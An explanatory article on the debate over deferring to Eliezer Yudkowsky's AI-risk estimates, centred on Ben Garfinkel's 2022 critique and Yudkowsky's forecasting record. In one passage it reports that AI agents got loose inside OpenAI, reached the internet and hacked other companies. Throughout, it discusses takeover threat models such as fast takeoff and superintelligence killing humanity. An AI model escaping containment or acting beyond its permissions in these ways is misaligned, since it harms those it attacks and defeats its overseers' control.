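# Deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI risk and the dispute over his track record

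## Yudkowsky, AI risk and the case Garfinkel made in 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who believes that AI far more capable than people will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with present methods. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he was warning of the danger long before most computer scientists took it seriously. Many people who now work on AI risk first met the idea in his writing, and some of them rely on his judgment as well as his arguments. Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher on AI governance, tried to dissuade them from this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He posted it in June 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Garfinkel argued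 that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other informed people, because his past forecasts about technology were mixed and overconfident.

### Yudkowsky's role and present position

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) reports that Yudkowsky published a manifesto in 1996 for reaching the singularity (the point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence) as fast as possible. He recanted in about 2003, after concluding that an AI able to improve itself would probably cause extinction. His institute, which had set out to build a superhuman AI, began studying how anybody could build one safely. Despite his criticism, Garfinkel names Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and spreading concern about AI risk, and thinks Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on the subject than anyone else.

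The concern centres on the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI aims that its makers would still endorse once it is powerful. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of obstacles on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky granted that human science could overcome every difficulty he named if it had a century and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because he believes that it will have neither and that the first attempt at a dangerously capable system has to succeed.

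In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, claim that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's, everyone will die. Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of this to the laws of physics, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*. His demands have ranged from a pause in AI training to military strikes on rogue data centres.

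Yudkowsky's near-certainty about human extinction is conditional on someone building superintelligence, which leaves room for hope that nobody will. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that he co-wrote, calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with current methods, but says in the same summary that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. MIRI (2024) had already said in its April newsletter that it was moving its main effort from technical research to public communication and policy. It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier development for a very long time.

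Yudkowsky has not softened his position since. In September 2026, on the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They reviewed a year in which AI agents had got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies, and they called on everyone to help. A month later, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. This is Soares's estimate, not Yudkowsky's, and it has to allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence within the decade, whereas the book's claim is about what happens if somebody does.

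Yudkowsky's p(doom), the probability he gives to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI, is harder to pin down than his reputation suggests. Garfinkel described it in 2022 as virtually 100%. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah took it to be something like 99.99%, while Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, guessed that it was less extreme once Yudkowsky had taken everything into account. Another commenter put it at around 95%, because Yudkowsky gives the 99.99% figure for a world "without miracles", meaning one in which his picture of the problem never turns out to be too pessimistic. Estimates also vary within MIRI. The five MIRI researchers who answered Bensinger's 2021 survey of researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

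### Deference in an everyday case

A house purchase shows what it means to defer. A buyer sees a crack in a wall and thinks there is a 20% chance that the foundations are failing. That number is the buyer's *credence*, the probability a person assigns to a claim. It is also the buyer's *inside view*, because it is based only on the buyer's own look at the wall and understanding of houses.

A surveyor then puts the chance at 70%. The buyer shows *epistemic deference* if they grow more worried only because the surveyor thinks so, rather than because of an argument, such as a gauge reading that shows the crack widened over the winter. Suppose the buyer gives the surveyor's estimate 70% of the weight and their own estimate of 20% the other 30%. These shares are *deference weights*. The weighted average, 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%, is the buyer's *all-things-considered view*, the belief a person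 holds after also allowing for what others think.

To decide how large the surveyor's share should be, the buyer might look at the surveyor's *track record*, meaning their past verdicts. The surveyor has good *calibration* if, of the houses they gave a 70% chance of failing foundations, about seven in ten had them. If only three in ten did, the surveyor is overconfident, and a sensible buyer discounts their next 70% estimate. Nobody can run this check on Yudkowsky's central forecast, because no one would be alive to score it if it came true. Garfinkel therefore looked at Yudkowsky's older forecasts about other things.

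### "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel wrote most of his post in reaction to Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the essay went up on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and suggested that people stop hoping for survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

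He defined dignity technically, as humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost exactly one bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Somebody who thinks the position nearly hopeless therefore still has something to work for, even if the gain looks negligible as a plain probability. Much of the essay was about how to act in that position. Yudkowsky warned readers against adopting a plan by assuming away the facts that doom it, and against lying to keep others calm.

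Garfinkel took the large reaction to the essay as evidence of deference. He thought the essay contained no significant new arguments, though he granted that *AGI Ruin*, a couple of months later, did. He also could not imagine the same text having nearly as much effect under another name. He reasoned that people must have been moved partly by the fact that Yudkowsky believed it.

Bensinger disputed this. Yudkowsky had already written hundreds of thousands of words explaining why he thinks alignment is hard, most recently in a long series of written debates that MIRI released in late 2021, so readers who took the essay seriously were not necessarily taking it on trust. He had also been giving similar odds for months. Bensinger blamed part of the alarm on the title. "Dying with dignity" usually means giving up treatment, but Yudkowsky was urging people to do whatever most improves the chance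 of survival. He answers "Don't be ridiculous" to the essay's first question, which is whether dignity means accepting death without a fight.

Another commenter asked how many people had read the debates, which were very long, poorly organised and without summaries. The commenter added that Garfinkel did not need to claim that readers only deferred, since a person can read the arguments on both sides and still let Yudkowsky decide how much each one counts, because of his standing and confidence. This seems right, and it weakens Bensinger's reply. The existence of the arguments shows that readers *could* have reached the conclusion by themselves, but neither side counted how many did. Some of the public reaction is consistent with either deference or independent judgment. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the essay, assumed that humanity was very likely doomed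 and objected only that the "dignity" framing was demotivating. Bensinger agreed with the general point that deference to Yudkowsky, direct and indirect, significantly influences many people's views.

### The argument and its exact conclusion

Garfinkel did not lay his case out in numbered steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. People who are forming a view of AI risk, newcomers above all, give some weight to what respected people believe, and it is reasonable that they do.
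2. Two facts favour giving Yudkowsky extra weight: he has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone, and he developed many of the early arguments.
3. His track record in forecasting technological risk is at best fairly mixed.
4. His errors lean towards dramatic claims that he holds with too much confidence, and his present estimate is a dramatic claim that he holds with great confidence.
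5. He does not seem to have taken these errors into account in public.
6. The faults in the record at least cancel the reasons for extra weight.
7. Therefore people estimating AI risk should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject at length.

Garfinkel's evidence for the mixed record is a handful of cases, from a forecast about nanotechnology in the 1990s to Yudkowsky's handling of particular arguments in the 2010s. His conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views also depends on the claim that Yudkowsky's faults cancel out his advantages. Garfinkel spelled out that claim only in the discussion afterwards, where he also said whom he was comparing Yudkowsky with, such as established alignment researchers or a typical member of the team that studied such questions at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety.

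Garfinkel's conclusion is about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve relative to other people's, and it doesn't imply ignoring him. Suppose nine well-informed people put p(doom) at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. A reader who ignores Yudkowsky and averages the rest gets 5%. Giving all ten equal weight produces about 14%, and giving Yudkowsky half the total weight produces 52%. Garfinkel's conclusion rules out the 52%, but it still lets Yudkowsky's opinion nearly triple the estimate. Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, stressed that many other experts are very concerned, and thought it plausible that misaligned AI deserves more attention than any other existential risk. He wasn't satisfied with equal weights either, because people differ in how much weight they deserve, and those who choose to spend years on AI risk may be inclined from the start to overestimate it.

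At the time, Garfinkel estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. He called this estimate volatile, and still extremely high. He did not claim that his own track record was better than Yudkowsky's.

The difference between a few percent and near-certainty mattered to Garfinkel for practical reasons. People who wrongly believe that AI will almost surely kill everyone may neglect other dangers, including other existential risks from AI, and may suffer anxiety and alienation. They may also make the field look irrational or cultish, which drives away recruits and lets outsiders dismiss the subject. He later added that someone with this belief might do something drastic and harmful. Because all of these harms depend on the belief being false or exaggerated, they explain why he thought the matter worth a public post but don't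 support his low estimate, and he didn't treat them as if they did. He also didn't want anyone to understate their real level of concern for the sake of appearances.

Garfinkel was also open about the limits of his evidence. He called his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and wrote that a fuller survey would surely show Yudkowsky in a better light. He had not fully read some of the works he discussed, Yudkowsky had not had time to check the text, and Garfinkel thought there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky's admirers already respect him highly and Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. That defence holds when the aim is to challenge a belief that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good, since a few clear misses can undermine it, but estimating his error rate would require counting his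 successes too.

Garfinkel's post criticized readers' habit of deferring to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has not asked anyone to defer to him, as Garfinkel said in his first footnote. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky has spent a huge amount of time explaining his reasons so that people can judge them, and has often warned against deferring too much (his book *Inadequate Equilibria* is partly about this).

### What Garfinkel took back and what he kept

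After several days of argument in the comments, Garfinkel posted a long reflection on his own piece. His most important concession was that he had given reasons for and evidence against giving Yudkowsky extra weight, but had done little to weigh them against each other. He accepted that a reader could fairly call the central thesis "importantly under-supported". He wrote that he should have either defended it properly or presented the post simply as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are.

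Garfinkel also regretted not saying where his examples came from. Some years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. Meanwhile, he kept hearing that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good. When "Death with Dignity" appeared, he took the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he could not show that these were the main beliefs behind each stage, so he dropped that claim and labelled the examples cherry-picked. His reflection still used the phrase "each stage", and a commenter objected that the only two examples with much force both came from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career.

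Garfinkel would have made his example about fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, clearer. His complaint was that the arguments of the 2000s had too many gaps to justify high confidence at the time, not that the field had since settled against fast takeoff. He might also have removed the example about "coherence arguments", which start from theorems about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Shah and another commenter had shown him a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky used them for.

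Garfinkel stood by the rest of his case. He still thought that deference to Yudkowsky shapes many people's views, that a widespread and mistaken belief in imminent doom would do real damage, and that people should discuss the track records of influential thinkers in public. He maintained that being early to an idea, or having done a great deal of good with it, does not make a person's current probability estimates reliable. He also still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions in Yudkowsky's record, and considered the nanotechnology forecast the closest parallel to what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

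## What Yudkowsky predicted and how it turned out

### Nanotechnology and the institute's own AI

In an essay he last updated in 1999, at about the age of twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He meant machines that build things atom by atom, which he thought could destroy the planet. He pointed to microscopes that could already position single atoms, and to laboratories that could turn any DNA sequence into a protein. He called deliberate misuse a virtual certainty, so he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first. Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that, as he understands it, this race was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. The machines Yudkowsky described still do not exist.

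The institute's AI never arrived either. In about 2001 Yudkowsky expected it to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020", most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute announced a new programming language, Flare, for the project and promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still looking for a few brilliant programmers to build an AI from a theory he had not yet published. Garfinkel knows of nothing important built on Yudkowsky's technical papers from this period.

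Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, found the premise of Flare ludicrous at the time, but recalls that almost no effort went into it. Gwern defends the papers because they addressed how to make a self-modifying AI safe with near certainty, which nobody can do yet. This is a fair defence of the papers as safety research, but it doesn't justify the expectation that a handful of people would soon build a superhuman AI.

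Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to using these forecasts at all. He thought that Yudkowsky had first written the nanotechnology passage in 1996, at about 17, and he compared quoting it to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel quoted the AI forecast but left out the next sentence, in which Yudkowsky called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky has also disowned the work, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name.

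Garfinkel replied that twenty is not so young, and that Yudkowsky had thought about nanotechnology at length, reached an unusual conclusion and helped found an organisation because of it. He added that the belief seems similar to Yudkowsky's present one, since both are confident, outlier forecasts that a new technology will soon kill everyone. He also said that old forecasts are useful because we can now check whether they were right.

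Yudkowsky's predictions about nanotechnology resemble his claims about AI, but less closely than Garfinkel suggests. He gave the wrong date for nanotechnology, and he was nearly certain about what would follow once it existed, which nobody has been able to test. His near-certainty about AI also concerns what follows once somebody builds it, and doesn't depend on a date. The nanotechnology case is therefore good evidence that he was once badly wrong about timing, but weaker evidence about the part of his view that people now find most extreme.

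### Has he admitted the errors?

Garfinkel criticized Yudkowsky for not publicly taking these misses into account. When Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to see that a superhuman AI would be dangerous. Habryka answered with a dialogue in which Yudkowsky quotes a 1999 forecast by "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, that self-improving AI would arrive in 2020 and "nanowar" before 2015. Yudkowsky treats the forecast as plainly wrong, and adds that hardly anyone around him then gave probability distributions for such things and that he had not yet read the research on biases in judgment. He also objects to people who make a mistake when young and then argue that nobody else can do better.

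So Yudkowsky has admitted the errors, but in an obscure place, and he has explained them only in part. Garfinkel wanted to know, more specifically, what Yudkowsky learned from having feared extinction by nanotechnology and how he has applied it to his fear of extinction by AI. The dialogue is about dates and doesn't answer that.

Yudkowsky has admitted some later mistakes more directly. He underestimated AI when he failed to foresee AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and he lost money betting against its rapid improvement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano adds that Yudkowsky wrongly bet against physicists on the existence of the Higgs boson. Neither mistake fits Garfinkel's view that Yudkowsky leans towards dramatic technological forecasts.

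### What survival shows

Human survival can count as evidence against someone who forecast extinction, even though nobody would be around to see the forecast come true. An example from the discussion of Garfinkel's post shows how. Suppose you are 99% sure that there is a bomb in the room, and that such a bomb has a 50% chance of exploding each minute. Ten minutes pass without an explosion. The chance of that is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, if there is a bomb, and 100% if there isn't. The odds that there is a bomb therefore fall from 99:1 to 99:1,024, or a probability of about 9%. You should be much less worried, even though you could not have observed an explosion.

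The more danger a forecast implied up to now, the more our survival counts against it. Survival counts considerably against a forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 and catastrophe soon afterwards, because many years have passed without the catastrophe. It barely tests the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

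In 2008 Yudkowsky began a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would "go FOOM", by which he meant that a single AI would improve itself over weeks or hours, rather than years, until it was far more capable than anything else on Earth. Hanson expected many groups to make small improvements and share them, so that the whole economy would speed up. They argued the matter again in front of an audience in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*.

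*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written when GPT-4 was the leading model, assesses the debate claim by claim and puts Hanson slightly ahead. That result depends on how much weight each claim gets, so it is more useful to judge the claims separately, using the three years of evidence since then.

Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the computing power researchers used for machine learning doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the progress depended on it. The leading systems of late 2026 still need enormous data centres. His defenders point out that running a trained model takes far less computing than training one, and that today's methods might have taken researchers a long way even on 2008 hardware. Yudkowsky attributes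 the reliance on computing power to the researchers' limitations. He may be right about what is possible in principle, but his forecast was about what people would actually do.

He was also wrong, so far, about who would build powerful AI. He imagined a small team with a few deep new insights building "a brain in a box in a basement". In 2011 he said that his institute would keep its most important insights private. He thought improvements would stay inside the project that made them, because AI systems would be too different from one another to share them. Hanson correctly expected designs to converge, as car designs had. Most leading systems are variants of one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. Christiano wrote that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, crazier than it had in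 2008. One commenter gave Yudkowsky some credit on a narrower point, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch instead of passing on what an older one has learned.

The success of general-purpose systems supports Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Hanson expected AI to need a great many separate tools and small insights, whereas Yudkowsky thought the AI of the time might be only about ten insights from human level, or even one or two. He also argued that an AI able to do a job like biological research could learn many others. Single models now write software, prove theorems and translate languages. But he has since claimed to have told Hanson that simple architectures would generalise widely, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear statement of this in the text. He has also said that he was surprised by how little complexity such systems needed. The outcome supports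 his side of the argument, but his forecast was still wrong because reality went further in his direction than he had predicted.

Yudkowsky was right about hand-built knowledge. Hanson praised Cyc, a project to type in millions of facts about the world and link them by logic, and expected serious AI projects to import those facts. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world, and no leading system today is built on it. Hanson's broader point, that AI would need a vast store of what people already know, has held up better than his example, because language models learn from a large share of everything humans have written. Against this point, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed every human at Go without studying any human games. But Go has fixed rules and a program can practise against itself without limit, which isn't true of most of the world.

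Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that computer copies of scanned human brains would come before AI that people programmed. Yudkowsky expected AI first, and he looks right about this too.

Nobody can yet judge who was right about the speed of takeoff, the debate's main subject. Garfinkel's most striking example is that Yudkowsky thought world output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. The quotation in Garfinkel's footnote is milder, since Yudkowsky said there that this figure "doesn't sound right" except for the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology, and that it might take some years to reach the critical point. The forecast was still extreme and had little support.

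By 2021 Yudkowsky was giving a wide range for how long takeoff might last. In a discussion with him and Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, described the options as running from two hours to two years, and took Yudkowsky's view to be "who knows" across the whole range. Christiano ruled out two hours. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more sharply about the world before takeoff. Yudkowsky expected the economy to make little use of AI until very late, much as it has little use for chimpanzees. Christiano expected AI to get steadily better at AI research, with the computing industry growing to perhaps 10 to 20% of world output before AI took over its own improvement. AI is already a very large industry without being superintelligent, so the run-up looks more like Christiano's picture, though it could still end in the sudden jump that Yudkowsky fears.

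The evidence on AI improving AI has changed since most people judged the debate. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI rewriting its own code would drive the jump in capability. For more than a decade, AI improved enormously while people did nearly all the work. He acknowledged that this surprised him and made him think AI might stay at roughly human level for a while before any explosion. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The mechanism he described is therefore partly in place, but inside companies that have thousands of employees and sell the same tools to everyone else. One commenter had already argued that programmers working three times faster with an AI assistant would be closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's, which still seems reasonable.

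People who know the debate well have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Christiano denies that Yudkowsky clearly won. He thinks Hanson's predictions of gradual, widely shared progress have matched the world better, but that Hanson's very long AI timelines look bad. Gwern is amazed that anyone considers Hanson vindicated, and describes modern AI as simple, general programs with vastly more computing power, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. That description of modern AI is accurate, but Gwern credits Yudkowsky with the point about computing power, which Yudkowsky got wrong. Bensinger thinks the debate is easier to interpret than critics claim, and rejects the suggestion that a stricter comparison would show Yudkowsky to be a worse thinker about AI than Christiano. He grants that the record contains failures as well as successes. Yudkowsky says he did better than Hanson.

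Christiano's reading fits the evidence best. Yudkowsky was ahead of others on how general AI would be and which research programmes were dead ends, but behind on what AI would take to build and how the work would be organised. His story of a sudden, local takeover depended most on those last two points.

### The arguments for AI risk

Garfinkel also accused Yudkowsky of trusting his own arguments too much. Yudkowsky recalls that his p(doom) was "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, the case still had large gaps, mainly its reliance on a fast takeoff. Habryka replied that the argument works about as well if takeoff lasts a year as if it lasts a week, and that few people in the field expect it to take decades. He thought Yudkowsky had, if anything, been underconfident. Whether Yudkowsky seems overconfident depends on how strong one finds the arguments about AI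 risk, so this dispute can't serve as independent evidence of his reliability.

The charge about coherence arguments concerns a 2016 introduction to AI risk, in which Yudkowsky used such arguments to support the idea that a very capable AI would pursue its goals single-mindedly. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes, a trader can keep offering it swaps until it has no pennies left. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences avoid such cycles and a few other inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising a *utility function*, a score for how good each outcome is.

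Rohin Shah objected that we can infer very little from the theorem about what an AI will do. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function if that function scores twitching highest. Garfinkel relied on this objection, though Shah later showed him a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky. Habryka, who had spent hours on the question with Shah, said that Yudkowsky never treated the theorem as sufficient. Habryka read the argument as also depending on the premise that competition rewards systems that don't waste resources by working against themselves. If Habryka is right, Yudkowsky may still have overrated the argument, but he did not make the simple error that the example depends on.

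Critics now also cite language models against Yudkowsky, because the models can discuss moral problems sensibly and usually work out what a person means by a vague request. He long stressed how complicated human values are, and one commenter on LessWrong argues that he greatly exaggerated this and so misjudged alignment. But Yudkowsky's case also applies to an AI that understands human values perfectly and doesn't care about them. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he rested it on three claims: that an intelligent system can have almost any goal, that most goals would give it a reason to take resources humans need, and that AI might become much more capable very quickly. The models' understanding is evidence against the view that the hard part is explaining to a machine what people want, but it is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the hard part is making the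 machine want it too.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky has rarely made numerical forecasts that people could soon check. The best-known exception is a bet with Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school students attempt six very hard problems. In late 2021 the two looked for near-term questions on which their views of AI led to different predictions, and found few others they could use.

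Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He and Yudkowsky bet credibility on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, within the normal time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano later wrote on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would count only complete solutions, that the system would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, and that nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems.

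In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that its experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano confirmed that the condition had been met, and the market resolved to yes.

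Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is weak evidence in his favour. Both men had thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold, with Yudkowsky giving it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. The usual way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to what happened, which here gives a *likelihood ratio* of 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, if this bet is the only evidence and the stated numbers reflect their real models of AI. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1. Ten independent wins at Yudkowsky's odds would raise his ratio to 1,024 to 1, which is why Christiano wanted more bets.

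There are reasons to update by less than a factor of two on this result. Christiano at first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, then moved this to a footnote and said it would be reasonable to update very little, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One reader suggested a factor of about 1.05. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, the result is stronger evidence that Christiano's estimate was too low than that Yudkowsky saw something others had missed.

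The contest was also a noisy test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the five solved problems as no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth as much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had expected some luck of this kind to matter, and had separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at under 4%. Neither of the two gold-medal systems solved it.

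The result still matters for the wider disagreement. Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, with a smaller rise if AI won in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. The second case occurred. Even the smaller rise is a move towards Yudkowsky's view, but it rests on the AI's performance, which would have justified the same rise if Yudkowsky had never made the bet.

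## How much weight a pioneer's judgment should get

### What counts as a record

Yudkowsky's hits and misses don't convert directly into a deference weight. Somebody first has to decide which of his past statements count.

In the 2022 LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto proposed a strict standard for giving forecasters credit. They must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

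Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, because its users' estimates about AI kept moving in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Predictable movement is a real fault in a forecast, since anyone who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. But Yudkowsky had not posted competing forecasts. When the Metaculus estimate moved in the same direction again a month later, he counted this as a successful prediction, because he had asked what the forecast would look like in three years. Commenters answered that if the estimate had stayed put, he could have said he was only asking a question. One added that most Metaculus users would also have expected such a move within three years. Jotto's first two requirements are meant to prevent arguments like this.

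Yudkowsky has said he avoids naming years because he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Jotto also rejected the argument that short-term questions can't test long-term judgment, saying that someone with good calibration on three-year questions about AI should at least have a better chance on thirty-year ones.

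Bensinger accused Jotto of a double standard. Yudkowsky had credited himself and the heads of two AI companies, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, with good track records. Jotto objected that their successes were qualitative and that "track record" should refer only to scored forecasts, but then shared Garfinkel's post, which also rests mostly on qualitative evidence. Bensinger pointed out that under Jotto's definition, the chemist Linus Pauling's track record would exclude both his discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. He guessed that even a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on advanced AI to trust.

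Jotto agreed that Garfinkel's post isn't a forecasting record, but thought critics are entitled to list the mistakes of people who imply, without scored forecasts, that they have foreseen events well. That is a fair reply to such people, but it doesn't establish how much to defer to Yudkowsky. Deciding that requires comparing him with other researchers, and Garfinkel did not search their old writings in the same way. He accepted that someone might be able to compile an equally damaging list for any other public intellectual. Scored forecasts can't settle the comparison either, because few people in this community have a significant record of them, as a later reviewer of Jotto's post noted. Readers are left with weaker evidence, such as the quality of people's arguments and who saw the problem first.

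### The case for extra weight

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought Garfinkel's conclusion plainly false. He argued that very few people produce important new ideas, and that hindsight makes it hard to see how badly everyone else would have done at inventing the arguments for AI risk. He called a mixed track record "the price of entry" for producing such ideas. If nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, he thought, it is mostly because that researcher has never made a big claim.

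Ngo also thought that Garfinkel's method wrongly favours people who say little and people who state their all-things-considered views instead of their inside views. If everyone gave such people the most weight, everyone would be deferring to people who were themselves deferring, and original thinkers would lose influence. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he wanted readers to correct for this and still move their views in Yudkowsky's general direction.

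Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war, but he saw several years before anyone else that there would be an atomic bomb and that it would endanger all of humanity. Kokotajlo judges a forecast against what other people believed at the time. He guesses that Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of self-improving AI in 2020 implied about a 15% chance that it would arrive between 2025 and 2030, the period Kokotajlo himself considers most likely. Nearly everyone else in 1999 would have put that chance at zero, and the most thoughtful at perhaps 1%.

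Kokotajlo's ranking supports giving Yudkowsky's judgment extra weight today less than the comparison suggests. He first called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, then decided Bostrom had probably been slightly better, even over twenty years. For the five years before the debate, he thought about a dozen people arguably had somewhat better records. He still put Yudkowsky among the ten people to defer to, but warned readers not to adopt his numbers. They might conclude that "we're probably doomed", but not that the chance of doom is 99%.

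Splitting deference equally among ten people gives Yudkowsky 10%, as does Garfinkel's rule if the pool has ten people. Garfinkel never said how large the pool is. If 199 informed people put p(doom) at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, the equal-weight average is about 5.5%. With only nine others at 5%, the average is about 14%. So two people who both accept "no more than anyone else" can disagree widely about how much influence Yudkowsky should have if they count different numbers of people as informed.

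### Being first and being right

Garfinkel, who comments on the EA Forum as bmg, replied that he didn't dispute Ngo's case that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but that whether to give unusual weight to Yudkowsky's probabilities is a separate question. He argued that the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. The same would be true of the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, if he were still alive. Since most people in the community already took AI risk seriously, Garfinkel thought the main open question was whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

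Garfinkel gave three reasons for trusting a pioneer *less*. Pioneers may be attached to their theory and want it to be true and important. They may have been early only because overconfidence led them to the conclusion before the evidence justified it. If a hundred people look at the same thin evidence and reach widely different estimates of a danger, whoever gives up a career to work on it will probably have one of the highest estimates, which is more likely than most to be too high. Pioneers have also had less opportunity to show open-mindedness than people who changed their minds later. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, at first publicly dismissed AI risk, then changed his mind and published an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel counts this in favour of Karnofsky's future judgment.

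Garfinkel still thought people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, all else being equal, partly because they have had the most time to think. But he thought other evidence could outweigh this.

He didn't want Yudkowsky's influence to count as a further reason to defer. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written all his work but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but his beliefs would be just as reliable. One commenter answered that the decision to publish is evidence too, because it shows Yudkowsky correctly judged which ideas were important. This is right, but it is far stronger evidence for his judgment about what deserves attention than for any particular probability estimate.

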